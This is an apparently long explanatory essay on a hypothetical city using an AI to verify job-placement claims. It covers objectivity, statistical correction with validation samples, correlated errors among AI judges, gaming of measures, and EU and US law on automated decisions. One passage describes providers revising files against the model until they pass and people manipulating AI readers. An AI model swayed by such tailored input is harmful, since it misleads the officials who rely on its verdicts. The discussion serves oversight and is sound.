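A list of the vendor's other customers would help the city find out whether its AI is neutral, and the city can measure neutrality with altered copies of files. To learn whether people believe the AI is neutral, it has to study the people, because their belief may be wrong. Half a stadium can think a fair referee was bribed, and British courts trusted Horizon's figures for years although the software had faults. The belief matters because people tend to stop arguing once a finding looks neutral, sometimes even about questions it has no bearing on.

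### Freedom from will

Scientists trusted machines as impartial recorders long before computers. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, trace this trust through scientific atlases, the illustrated books that taught anatomists and botanists what a specimen should look like. Early atlas makers were proud of their judgement. The anatomist Albinus, for example, combined features of several bodies to draw one better than any of them. In the later nineteenth century, scientists came to see such choices as a temptation to resist. They wanted pictures of individual specimens, flaws included, and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Daston and Galison write that machines offered "freedom from will". They call the new ideal mechanical objectivity, which means keeping personal judgement out of a result by leaving the work to a machine or a strict procedure.

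Many paintings looked more like their subjects than early photographs did, if only because painters used colour. According to Daston and Galison, scientists prized the photograph less for its accuracy than because the camera seemed to work without human intervention. The city official who says that a machine has no reason to be biased makes much the same appeal.

People's choices still affected the pictures, though. Francis Galton exposed one photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals in turn, hoping to obtain the typical criminal face without an artist's bias. The camera blended the faces mechanically, but someone had to decide whose portraits to include. X-rays had a similar problem, because moving the tube or turning the patient could make an outline vanish. Surgeons feared at the time that patients would use X-rays against them in malpractice suits, and a Dr Ames complained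 that "the ray has many tricks". Daston and Galison conclude from these disputes that the new techniques moved the suspected sources of subjectivity without eliminating them.

A language model has a weaker claim to mechanical objectivity than a camera has. Nineteenth-century scientists liked machines partly because machines worked without theory or judgment. A language model learns from what people have written, and the city wants it precisely because it can interpret a string of text messages. People who trust it as they would trust a camera are wrongly assuming that it adds no interpretation of its own.

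### Officials whose judgement nobody trusts

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that governments rely so heavily on numbers because of political pressure. The more usual explanation is that officials copied the natural sciences. An engineer whom everyone trusts can say that in his experience a dam is worth building. If outsiders suspect him of doing favours, he needs a rule that would give the same answer whoever applied it. Unelected officials feel this need most, because they can't point to a mandate from voters.

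His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which he summarises in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996). From 1936 the Corps could build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits would exceed the costs. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and asked few hard questions. Electricity companies and railroads, which objected to competition from public dams and canals, made the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates.

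Then the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control was to decide which agency got the job. But the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. The political fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent another one, the government moved towards uniform methods and recruited economists to apply them.

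Porter thinks these economists gained influence because people assumed they were only following rules. He calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Similarly, leaders of American accounting argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a company's figures need expert interpretation, but regulators pressed for standard categories. Porter says accountants went on making judgements behind "the appearance of merely performing routine computations".

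Porter's argument suggests that the city could want an AI even if it were no more accurate than human auditors. An official whom providers suspect of rejecting claims to save money is safer saying "the AI checked it" than "I checked it". Distrust doesn't explain every use of numbers, though. Porter grants that people who handle money will count it anyway, and a count may be the best evidence available.

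### How a value comes to look like a fact

In the city, a contested view of what makes a job decent could come to look like a fact in four steps.

1. Someone picks a definition. A committee decides that any paid work in month six counts as decent, perhaps because payslips make that easy to check.
2. A system applies it. The AI reads all 10,000 files and correctly finds 7,100 people with paid work.
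3. The city publishes the figure without the definition. Its press release says that AI has verified that 71 percent of former trainees are in decent work.
4. Officials tell critics that they are disputing the data. A resident says that one shift a month isn't decent work, and an official replies that the AI read every file.

Nobody has lied, and the official's reply is true, but the resident wasn't complaining about how carefully anyone had read the files. Under the stricter definition of 20 hours a week at a living wage, the same files would have given 54 percent. The third step does most of the harm, because after it the resident can't object to the choice until she discovers that somebody made one.

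Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for a similar process, in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. They don't assume the auditors mean to hide anything. In the city, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the AI had applied the definition correctly, which would make the press release look even more credible although nobody had examined the definition.

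Habit can make a machine's finding look neutral, just as a press release can. Branford and Kraft give the example of Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a piece of text is. A popular test of language models relies on its scores, so the program became an accepted standard for toxicity despite its known biases and conceptual problems. Once enough people have built on a definition, questioning it also means questioning the work that depends on it.

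The Kings River dispute never got past the second step, because two agencies produced contradictory results and everyone could see that the method affected the answer. If only the Corps had calculated the benefits, people might have taken its answer for a fact about the river.

### Experiments on trust in machines

The fourth step works best if people believe what a machine reports. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, but most measure whether people rely on a machine, which isn't quite the same as thinking it neutral. A driver may rely on a satnav just because its directions are usually right.

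Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged people's guesses. Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30 percent when they thought people had. The two averages were 0.42 standard deviations apart, which by convention is between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and who would find whom attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of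 the attraction experiment, predicted the opposite.

Those researchers probably had in mind Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people forecast how well MBA students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the right answer after each one. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's next forecasts or their own. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. The other four studies, with between 206 and 1,036 participants, had similar results.

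The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen any forecasts, chose the model more often than the human.

Two reviews that combined the results of many such experiments do not support the idea that people automatically defer to machines. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they favoured humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They argue that this aversion depends on context, is changing fast and often results from the way researchers study it.

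In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), people who compared fact-checking articles by language models and human writers often described the models' articles as calmer and more objective, and found some of the human ones "angry" or "accusatory". These readers were responding partly to tone, and a calm article can still leave out important evidence. A vendor could therefore make a biased verifier look fairer by making its reports more polite.

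*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) tested how people respond to a fact-checker that doesn't look neutral. In two experiments, 705 Americans of varied politics discussed headlines with chatbots that either shared or opposed their politics. Both kinds of chatbot led participants to trust false headlines less and true ones more. Opposing chatbots raised trust slightly less, but only for true headlines that were politically distant. Participants also changed their minds when the chatbot's check was wrong or reached no conclusion. If this holds for other kinds of finding, a verifier doesn't have to look neutral to be believed, and warning people about its leanings may do little to protect them from its mistakes.

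Opinions on AI in legal disputes are more divided. One respondent in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) thought that AI "takes much more into account than a judge could", while another found it "easily manipulated". Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is using them, which supports the second view. The two respondents' comments don't show how common each view is.

### Why people disagree about the same machine

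The kind of task explains part of the variation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, reports that people judged algorithms and humans similarly on mechanical tasks such as scheduling. They thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, and found it dehumanising to be assessed by a machine. But the same task can seem mechanical to one person and personal to another. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who considers ranking CVs impersonal, while the applicants see their applications as very personal. In the city, the treasurer may see a sum of hours and wages where the hospital cleaner sees a machine judging her job. The people who buy the verifier may therefore be quicker to call it neutral than the people it assesses.

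*Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, found that people choosing between an algorithm and a human decision-maker cared more about the relative costs and benefits to themselves than about relative accuracy. The finding is about which decision-maker people prefer, and they may judge neutrality differently. But if self-interest also affects how they judge neutrality, a provider whose claims nearly all pass or nearly all fail is a poor judge of whether the AI is neutral.

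Seeing a mistake also lowers trust, as Dietvorst and his colleagues found, but people have to recognise it as a mistake. Their participants saw the right answer after every forecast. People who read a chatbot's fact-check usually don't see the right answer, which may be why they followed the wrong fact-checks. The city's residents mostly wouldn't see it either. If a local newspaper then published one absurd verdict, they might turn against the AI even if the human auditors had made more mistakes, because nobody had published the auditors' mistakes.

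### When looking neutral does harm

Looking neutral can be useful. Suppose the council and the providers have agreed on 20 hours a week at a living wage, and a provider claims $2,000 for a cook whose payslips show 19 hours. Both sides are better off accepting the verifier's answer, because a long dispute could easily cost more than the claim is worth. The Kings River fight shows what can happen without a method that both sides accept. The verifier still has to be accurate, since people may accept its wrong answers just as readily.

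A finding does harm when it ends a dispute about the definition itself. Porter agrees with critics that governments adopted cost-benefit methods "to contain or bypass public debate", but his history also shows that a calculation can open a debate. Because the Corps had to defend its figures in public hearings, the railroads could attack its interest rates and freight forecasts. This would have been harder if the Corps had relied on its engineers' experience. The railroads won few of these disputes, but they made it difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion. However, the railroads could afford experts, and the Corps had a method it could explain. A cleaner can't hire an economist, and she has no method to attack if the city asked its AI for a verdict without writing a rule.

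The city can sort most objections by asking whether a perfect reading of the file would answer them. Rechecking the payslips can help resolve a provider's objection that the cleaner worked 31 hours, not the 24 the AI counted, but it won't help with a resident's objection that 24 hours ought to be enough.

Some objections are harder to sort. Suppose the cleaner has a 30-hour contract but spent half of month six on paid sick leave. The provider claims 30 hours a week and the AI counts 15. The two sides disagree about whether sick leave counts as work, which the council never decided, but the objection looks like a complaint about arithmetic. If the city treats it as a dispute about data, it will run the file again, get 15 hours again and tell the provider that the AI has confirmed its finding.

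## Errors, shared errors and gaming

Suppose the council settles the sick-leave question and others like it. Decent work now means at least 20 hours a week at a living wage, paid leave counts as work, and the city has fixed the AI's instructions. The AI reads all 10,000 claims and passes 6,200, which makes the bill $12.4 million. Any remaining mistakes are in applying the rule, and the city can estimate their number by checking some of the claims itself.

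### Correcting the total

The city picks 400 claims at random. Experienced staff check each one without seeing the AI's verdict, phoning the employer and the trainee when necessary. These claims are a validation sample, which the city uses to learn how the AI errs.

| | People accepted | People rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passed | 200 | 48 | 248 |
| AI rejected | 16 | 136 | 152 |
| Total | 216 | 184 | 400 |

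People rejected 48 claims that the AI had passed, which is 12 percent of the sample, and accepted 16 that it had rejected, which is 4 percent. These mistakes partly cancel out and leave the AI's figure 8 points too high. To correct it, the city counts each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, and uses this formula:

*Corrected share = AI average over all cases + average of (human − AI) in the sample*

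For the city, this is 62 percent plus (4 − 12) percent, or 54 percent. The city should pay for about 5,400 people. It would overpay by about $1.6 million if it used the uncorrected total.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its current name, though survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. The method requires no assumptions about how the model works. Dell and Rambachan point out that the AI can even be badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. An inaccurate AI makes the corrected figure less precise but not invalid.

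The city could also ignore the AI and use only the human verdicts, which give the same estimate of 54 percent (216 out of 400). But that estimate has a margin of error of 4.9 points (at 95 percent confidence), compared with about 3.8 for the corrected figure. Both margins are 1.96 × √(variance ÷ 400). The variance of the human verdicts is 0.54 × 0.46, or 0.248. The variance of the differences between human and AI verdicts is only 0.16 − 0.08², or 0.154, because 84 percent of those differences are zero. A sample that happens to contain too many good jobs distorts a simple count much more than it distorts a comparison of two verdicts on the same file.

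Without the AI, staff would have to check about 650 claims to reach 3.8 points. The AI's 10,000 verdicts therefore add as much precision as about 250 careful human checks, which is useful but perhaps less than one would expect from a system that reads everything. A worse AI might add nothing. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in their guide, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, that the method isn't automatically more precise than using the human sample alone. In the city, it would be less precise if the AI and the staff disagreed on more than about a quarter of the claims.

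A margin of 3.8 points is still about $770,000 in either direction. The city can narrow the margin by checking more claims, but it would need 1,600 checks to halve it. American states will soon face the same problem with SNAP, the national food aid programme. From October 2027, what a state must pay towards benefits will depend on its error rate, which officials estimate from a small sample. The Hamilton Project expects random chance to affect the bills substantially.

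### The individual findings

The staff disagreed with the AI on 64 of the 400 claims, or 16 percent. If the staff were right, about 1,600 of the 10,000 findings are wrong. Roughly 1,200 people passed without having decent work, and 400 failed although they have it. The city can fix the 64 errors it found, but nobody can identify the other 1,500 or so. The finding about the hospital cleaner may be one of them, and the correction won't help her unless somebody reconsiders her case.

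This also makes it hard to divide the corrected total among the providers. Suppose there are five, with 2,000 trainees each. The simplest solution is to take 8 points off every provider's result, which would cost each of them $320,000. But if all the excess came from one provider, the other four would together lose $1.28 million for errors in someone else's files. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises the same problem for AI models that grade other models, since a correction may not work equally well for every model being graded.

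The city could instead calculate a separate correction for each provider. But with only 80 sampled claims from each, the margin of error would be about 8.6 points, larger than the correction itself.

### When the correction fails

The method depends on a random sample. Suppose staff skip claims where the employer doesn't answer the phone. Some of those employers may not exist, so the remaining claims will make the AI look more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues tested this kind of problem on house prices. When the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every method they tried gave biased results, including using only the known prices.

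A random sample can give some claims a higher chance of selection than others. The city can check one in ten doubtful claims and one in fifty ordinary ones, provided it counts each doubtful claim it checks as ten and each ordinary one as fifty. But every claim must have some chance of selection. Dell and Rambachan criticise researchers who check only texts containing certain keywords, because a model's errors may well depend on which words a text contains.

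A correction also applies only to the model the city checked and the claims it sampled. Suppose next year the AI passes 7,000 of 10,000 claims, and the city saves money by reusing this year's 400 checks. Dell and Rambachan describe two assumptions, either of which would allow this, but the two give different answers.

| What stays the same | This year's figures | Next year's estimate |
|---|---|---|
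| How often the AI passes good and bad jobs ("measurement stability") | It passed 92.6 percent of people with decent work and 26.1 percent of people without it | 66 percent |
| What a verdict means ("outcome stability") | 80.6 percent of people it passed had decent work, as did 10.5 percent of those it rejected | 60 percent |

The gap is worth about $1.3 million. If the only change is that more trainees found good jobs, measurement stability is the more plausible assumption, because the AI reads each payslip the same way regardless of how many show good jobs. If the vendor has updated the model or a large employer has changed its payslips, both assumptions could fail. A new sample takes 400 checks and removes the need for either assumption.

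The vendor mustn't train the model on the validation sample either. Doing so, which Song and colleagues call "double-dipping", makes the AI's errors look smaller than they are on other cases and makes the margin too narrow. If the vendor wants to use the staff's 400 answers to improve its product, the city will have to check different claims to test the improved version.

Careless human checks are the hardest problem to notice. Suppose the staff do see the AI's verdicts, trust them too much and miss half of its mistakes. The correction shrinks from 8 points to 4, so the city reports 58 percent and overpays by $800,000. The margin of error also shrinks, to about 2.7 points, because the staff and the AI seem to agree more. The reported range, about 55 to 61 percent, excludes the true figure. Better statistics can't fix this. Dell and Rambachan say that validation data with arbitrary errors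 cannot correct an AI with arbitrary errors, and they recommend a modest sample of the highest quality. For a yes-or-no question, a couple of hundred good checks are often enough if the AI is reasonably accurate.

People make honest mistakes too, and the AI may have been right about some of the 64 disputed claims, so the city might have a senior auditor recheck them. But if she rechecks only disagreements, every change she makes will move the human answers towards the AI's, and she'll never find a claim that both got wrong. She should also recheck some of the claims where the human and AI answers agreed.

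### Whether a second AI is a second witness

All this checking is slow, and a vendor might offer to replace it with two more AIs and a majority vote. The idea draws on the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Suppose each of three AIs is wrong on 10 percent of claims. If their errors are independent, exactly two will be wrong on 2.7 percent of claims (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three on 0.1 percent, so the majority will be wrong on only 2.8 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong on 10 percent, and the city will have paid for two extra AIs without reducing errors.

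The evidence suggests that different models share errors more often than a buyer would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

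When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, so buying from several vendors helps a little. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had publicly stated a direct relationship between the models, so a city that bought both would have had little reason to suspect that their errors were so similar.

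A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so AIs that fail on the same file will agree with each other, and the city needs to know how often that happens. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. On one set of 400 pairs, the models were right about 92 percent of the time on average, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority verdict was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent for three independent judges who were each about 92 percent accurate. On a harder set of 300 pairs, the models were right 71 percent of the time on average, and their majority verdict was right only 68 percent of the time.

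The researchers also estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, using the formula *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, *r* was 0.56 on the first set, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. This figure measures how much independent information the panel contains, but doesn't predict how accurate its majority will be.

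Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote doesn't show which model is right.

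Hard cases, which human witnesses would also get wrong, explain only a small part of the overlap. Kohli found that difficulty accounted for less than 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5 percent when measured more finely. The same calculation for people gave the equivalent of about 5.8 independent judges, so human panels share errors too, though fewer. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

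A second AI is still useful when it disagrees with the first. Under a complete rule, two opposite verdicts on one file can't both be right, so a person ought to read any file on which the AIs disagree. Disagreements can also show which claims to check more often in the validation sample. If the city thinks a false payment is worse than a false refusal, it could require every AI to approve a claim before paying it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) offers a way to choose such thresholds, based on votes from 28 models. But the city first needs to know how often its AIs err together, which it can learn only from cases with known answers.

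In theory, a system could estimate its AIs' error rates without human checks. Dell and Rambachan describe a classical result that the error rates of three sources can be calculated from their pattern of agreement, provided that each is better than chance and they err independently. But if three AIs always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every file, and the method would put their error rates at zero.

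Even AIs with nothing in common might all accept the same forged payslip. Caban (2026) makes this point in *Measurement Without Validity* about AI testing, where several judges often score the same artificial conversation: "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Calling the employer is closer to consulting a second witness than reading the payslip again is.

### Who checks the checkers

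If city staff must check the AI before the city can trust it, one may reasonably ask who checks the staff. In his Route Fifty commentary, Alan Shark lists the same problem among the risks of having AI audit AI, since the auditing AI would need an auditor too. He suggests that people must stay involved at some point, or that there might "perhaps" be a third layer of AI.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the third layer is a poor idea. When they used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. An AI auditor would tend to approve the verifier's mistakes for the same reason.

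With people, the regress is less of a problem than it sounds, because each layer can be much smaller than the one below. Suppose a senior auditor independently rechecks a random 40 of the 400 claims. If the staff had missed half of the AI's mistakes, 8 percent of their answers would be wrong, and she would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error. She couldn't measure their error rate precisely, but she would know that something was wrong. Someone could then recheck four of her 40, and the two extra layers would add only 44 checks to the original 400.

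More layers don't help if the people in them want the same result, as SNAP, the US food aid program, shows. Each state reviews a sample of its own decisions about who gets aid and how much, according to *SNAP Quality Control* from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Federal staff then review some of those cases again, and a statistical formula combines both sets of results into the state's error rate. The structure resembles the city's, with state reviewers in the middle. The federal recheck covered about 25,000 cases, according to USDA (2018).

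USDA paid bonuses to the states with the lowest and most improved error rates, and could fine states whose rates were high and not improving. In 2010 Virginia hired a consultant to bring its rate down. According to the Justice Department, Virginia later admitted that the consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they couldn't, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. As a result, the sample was no longer random and reviewers weren't checking cases honestly. In its settlement with the consultant, the Justice Department alleged that such advice had led several states to receive bonuses they hadn't earned.

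A federal recheck throughout these years did not prevent this. It took another layer of oversight, the department's inspector general (USDA OIG), to report that states had weakened the process by using consultants and error review committees. USDA published no error rates for 2015 and 2016 while it reviewed the system in all 50 states. The inspector general received no bonus for a low error rate, and the pay and budget of the city's senior auditor shouldn't depend on the size of the correction either.

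### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

So far the providers have sent in their files without trying to influence the result, but at $2,000 a claim they have a reason to try. Two laws from the 1970s describe what tends to happen next. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

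Goodhart's law applies even when nobody cheats. Before the scheme, a tidy set of payslips may have been a good sign of a stable job. Once payslips are worth $2,000, providers will steer trainees towards employers with good paperwork and spend evenings chasing missing documents. More files will then contain tidy payslips, but the jobs will be no more stable. Campbell's law also covers the harm to the courses themselves, since the paperwork takes time away from teaching.

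Campbell gave the example of schools in Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, which around 1970 paid a private contractor according to how much its pupils' test scores rose. The contractor taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test, so their higher scores no longer showed what they had learned.

People adapt to automated assessors in the same way. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2020), Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied the reports that American companies file with their financial regulator. Investors' software downloads these reports and judges their tone, partly by counting negative words, so a company can make its report seem more positive by replacing "loss" with a milder word, even though its finances are unchanged. In 2011 two finance researchers published an improved list of words to count. Afterwards, companies whose reports attracted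 many machine downloads cut back on the listed words more than other companies did. They did not similarly cut words that only an older, general-purpose list counted as negative. The study is observational, but the timing and the choice of words are hard to explain unless companies were writing for the software.

An AI verifier may be easier to game than a team of auditors because it is consistent. Auditors can react differently to the same style of summary, but whatever sways a single AI once will probably sway it in every similar file. A provider that has the model and its instructions so it can challenge a rejection could also use them to test and revise next year's files until they pass. Some people will also try to manipulate AI readers, so the city shouldn't treat a file from an interested party as neutral evidence.

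The correction formula can remove the effect of gaming from the total only if the staff detect the gaming. Staff who read the same polished file as the AI may make the same mistake, and the sample will then show no error. Staff who phone the employer have a better chance of catching it.

### What it takes to deter a false record

Checks can also discourage providers from cheating. Suppose a false employment record costs a provider $300 to produce and earns $2,000 if nobody notices, for a profit of $1,700. The city's 400 checks cover 4 percent of claims. If a check always exposes a false record, cheating loses money on average only when being caught costs the provider more than $42,500 ($1,700 divided by 0.04). The lost payment accounts for $2,000 of that, and the rest has to come from fines or lost business.

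| Cost to the provider if caught | Share of claims the city must check |
|---|---|
| $2,000 (it only loses the payment) | 85 percent |
| $10,000 | 17 percent |
| $42,500 | 4 percent |

If a check exposes only half of the false records, the required cost doubles to $85,000. The calculation also assumes that providers know the odds and care only about average profit. A smaller cost may deter a charity that fears for its reputation, while a fine may not deter a firm that expects to go bankrupt before paying it.

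The same 400 checks can deter more fraud if the city rechecks all of a provider's claims after finding one false record. A provider that forges 50 records has an 87 percent chance that at least one falls in the sample. If the full recheck then finds all 50, the provider loses $100,000 in payments, and on average the scheme loses a little money even without a fine. But a provider that forges only ten records has about a one in three chance of being caught and would still profit on average, so the city needs a fine for small frauds.

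Large fines are also risky, because staff make mistakes too. If staff wrongly called 1 percent of the sampled claims false, honest providers would face four penalties of $42,500, or $170,000 in total. Before imposing a penalty that large, the city needs proof that somebody falsified a record, not just a reviewer's disagreement with the AI.

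## When a measurement becomes a decision

Fining a provider $42,500 for a forged record is a decision the city would expect an official to make and defend. Refusing a single $2,000 payment is also a decision, though it looks more like bookkeeping. The AI finds that the hospital cleaner isn't in decent work, the treasurer's office leaves her off the list, and her provider gets nothing for her. Somebody decided that this finding means no payment, but it isn't obvious who.

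### Advice, approval and automatic payment

The city could use the AI's verdict in three ways when deciding whether to pay the $2,000. It could treat the verdict as advice. The AI would report that the cleaner works 24 hours a week at $17 an hour, and an official would weigh this with whatever else she knows. It could require the official's approval, in which case the AI might recommend "refuse" and she would accept or overturn that. Or it could make payment automatic, so that the verdict releases or blocks the money and nobody looks at the file unless someone complains.

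Only automatic payment formally leaves out the human decision-maker, but advice can turn into approval, and approval into nearly automatic payment, without anyone changing the contract.

Lack of time is the most common reason officials approve an AI's recommendations without checking them carefully. An official with two weeks, or 80 working hours, to review 10,000 recommendations has about 29 seconds for each. A careful check with a phone call might take half an hour, or 5,000 hours for all of them. She will probably glance at each recommendation and approve it unless it looks absurd.

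More time won't help if she lacks information. If her screen shows only the verdict and a summary the AI wrote, she could spend all morning on the cleaner's case and still have no other evidence to check the verdict against. She also needs the authority to overturn it. An official who must write a page of reasons each time she overturns the AI, but none when she agrees, will learn to agree with it.

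The city can estimate how often the AI's measurement has in effect become the decision by comparing the number of verdicts the official overturned with the AI's error rate. The number overturned isn't enough on its own, because even a good reviewer would rarely overturn an accurate AI. Based on the validation sample, about 1,600 of 10,000 verdicts would be wrong. If the official overturned 50, she caught at most about 3 percent of the errors, though the city's records would show all 10,000 verdicts as human decisions.

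### When a score is itself a decision

The same problem arose in European law over credit scoring. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked about her data, the agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

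Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to bring in a human, give their side and contest the result.

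SCHUFA argued that its credit scores were not themselves automated decisions. This was reasonable, because a bank employee might review the score before refusing a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The EU court held that when clients draw so strongly on a score, producing it is itself an automated decision. The bank employee's role is then largely irrelevant, because no person takes part in calculating the score.

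The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. According to the law firm Michalsons, the judges then returned the case to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides an exception for this kind of scoring.

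The ruling doesn't set a percentage above which a client relies "strongly" on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the EU court took its description of the banks' behaviour from the German court, so a later case could be decided differently on different facts. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because banks that refuse 99 percent of low scorers may be following the score blindly, or may have checked it and found it right.

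European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that organisations can't avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The official with 29 seconds per claim would probably not meet this standard.

If the invented city were in the EU, though, Article 22 might not help those who complain most, because it protects individuals and the party that loses $2,000 is usually a company. The cleaner could rely on Article 22 if the verdict significantly affected her, for instance if the city also used the verdict to cut her benefits, but probably not if it affected only the provider's invoice.

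Article 22 may also become weaker. The European Commission has proposed rules that would make automated decisions easier, replacing what AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls a general ban. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that change.

### What the AI Act requires

While the GDPR protects the person a decision affects, the EU's AI Act tries to make the system itself fit for people to oversee. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and many of the uses it lists as high-risk are forms of measurement. According to Statewatch's *Annex I*, they include monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, judging who is eligible for essential public benefits, scoring people's credit, and assessing risk for life and health insurance. Education is also one of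 the eight areas on the list, so systems that grade students can be high-risk too.

Article 14 requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

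None of these duties applies yet to the uses on the list. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Some older systems have later deadlines, including 2 August 2030 for those that public authorities already use.

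The city's verifier might fall outside the list because it evaluates the cleaner's job, not her performance in it or her eligibility for a benefit. The same system, giving the same verdict, would be high-risk if officials used that verdict to decide whether she still qualified for income support.

The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas if they don't pose a significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. (The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.) In SCHUFA's case, the EU court rejected a similar argument from the agency's side, that the score was a preparatory act. A vendor who relies on the exemption will need to know how its customers use the output, because they may follow it every time even if it is labelled "preparatory".

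### Workday and the employers

SCHUFA's defence has an American counterpart. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. The software processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

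Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It also denies that they decide anything, and says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

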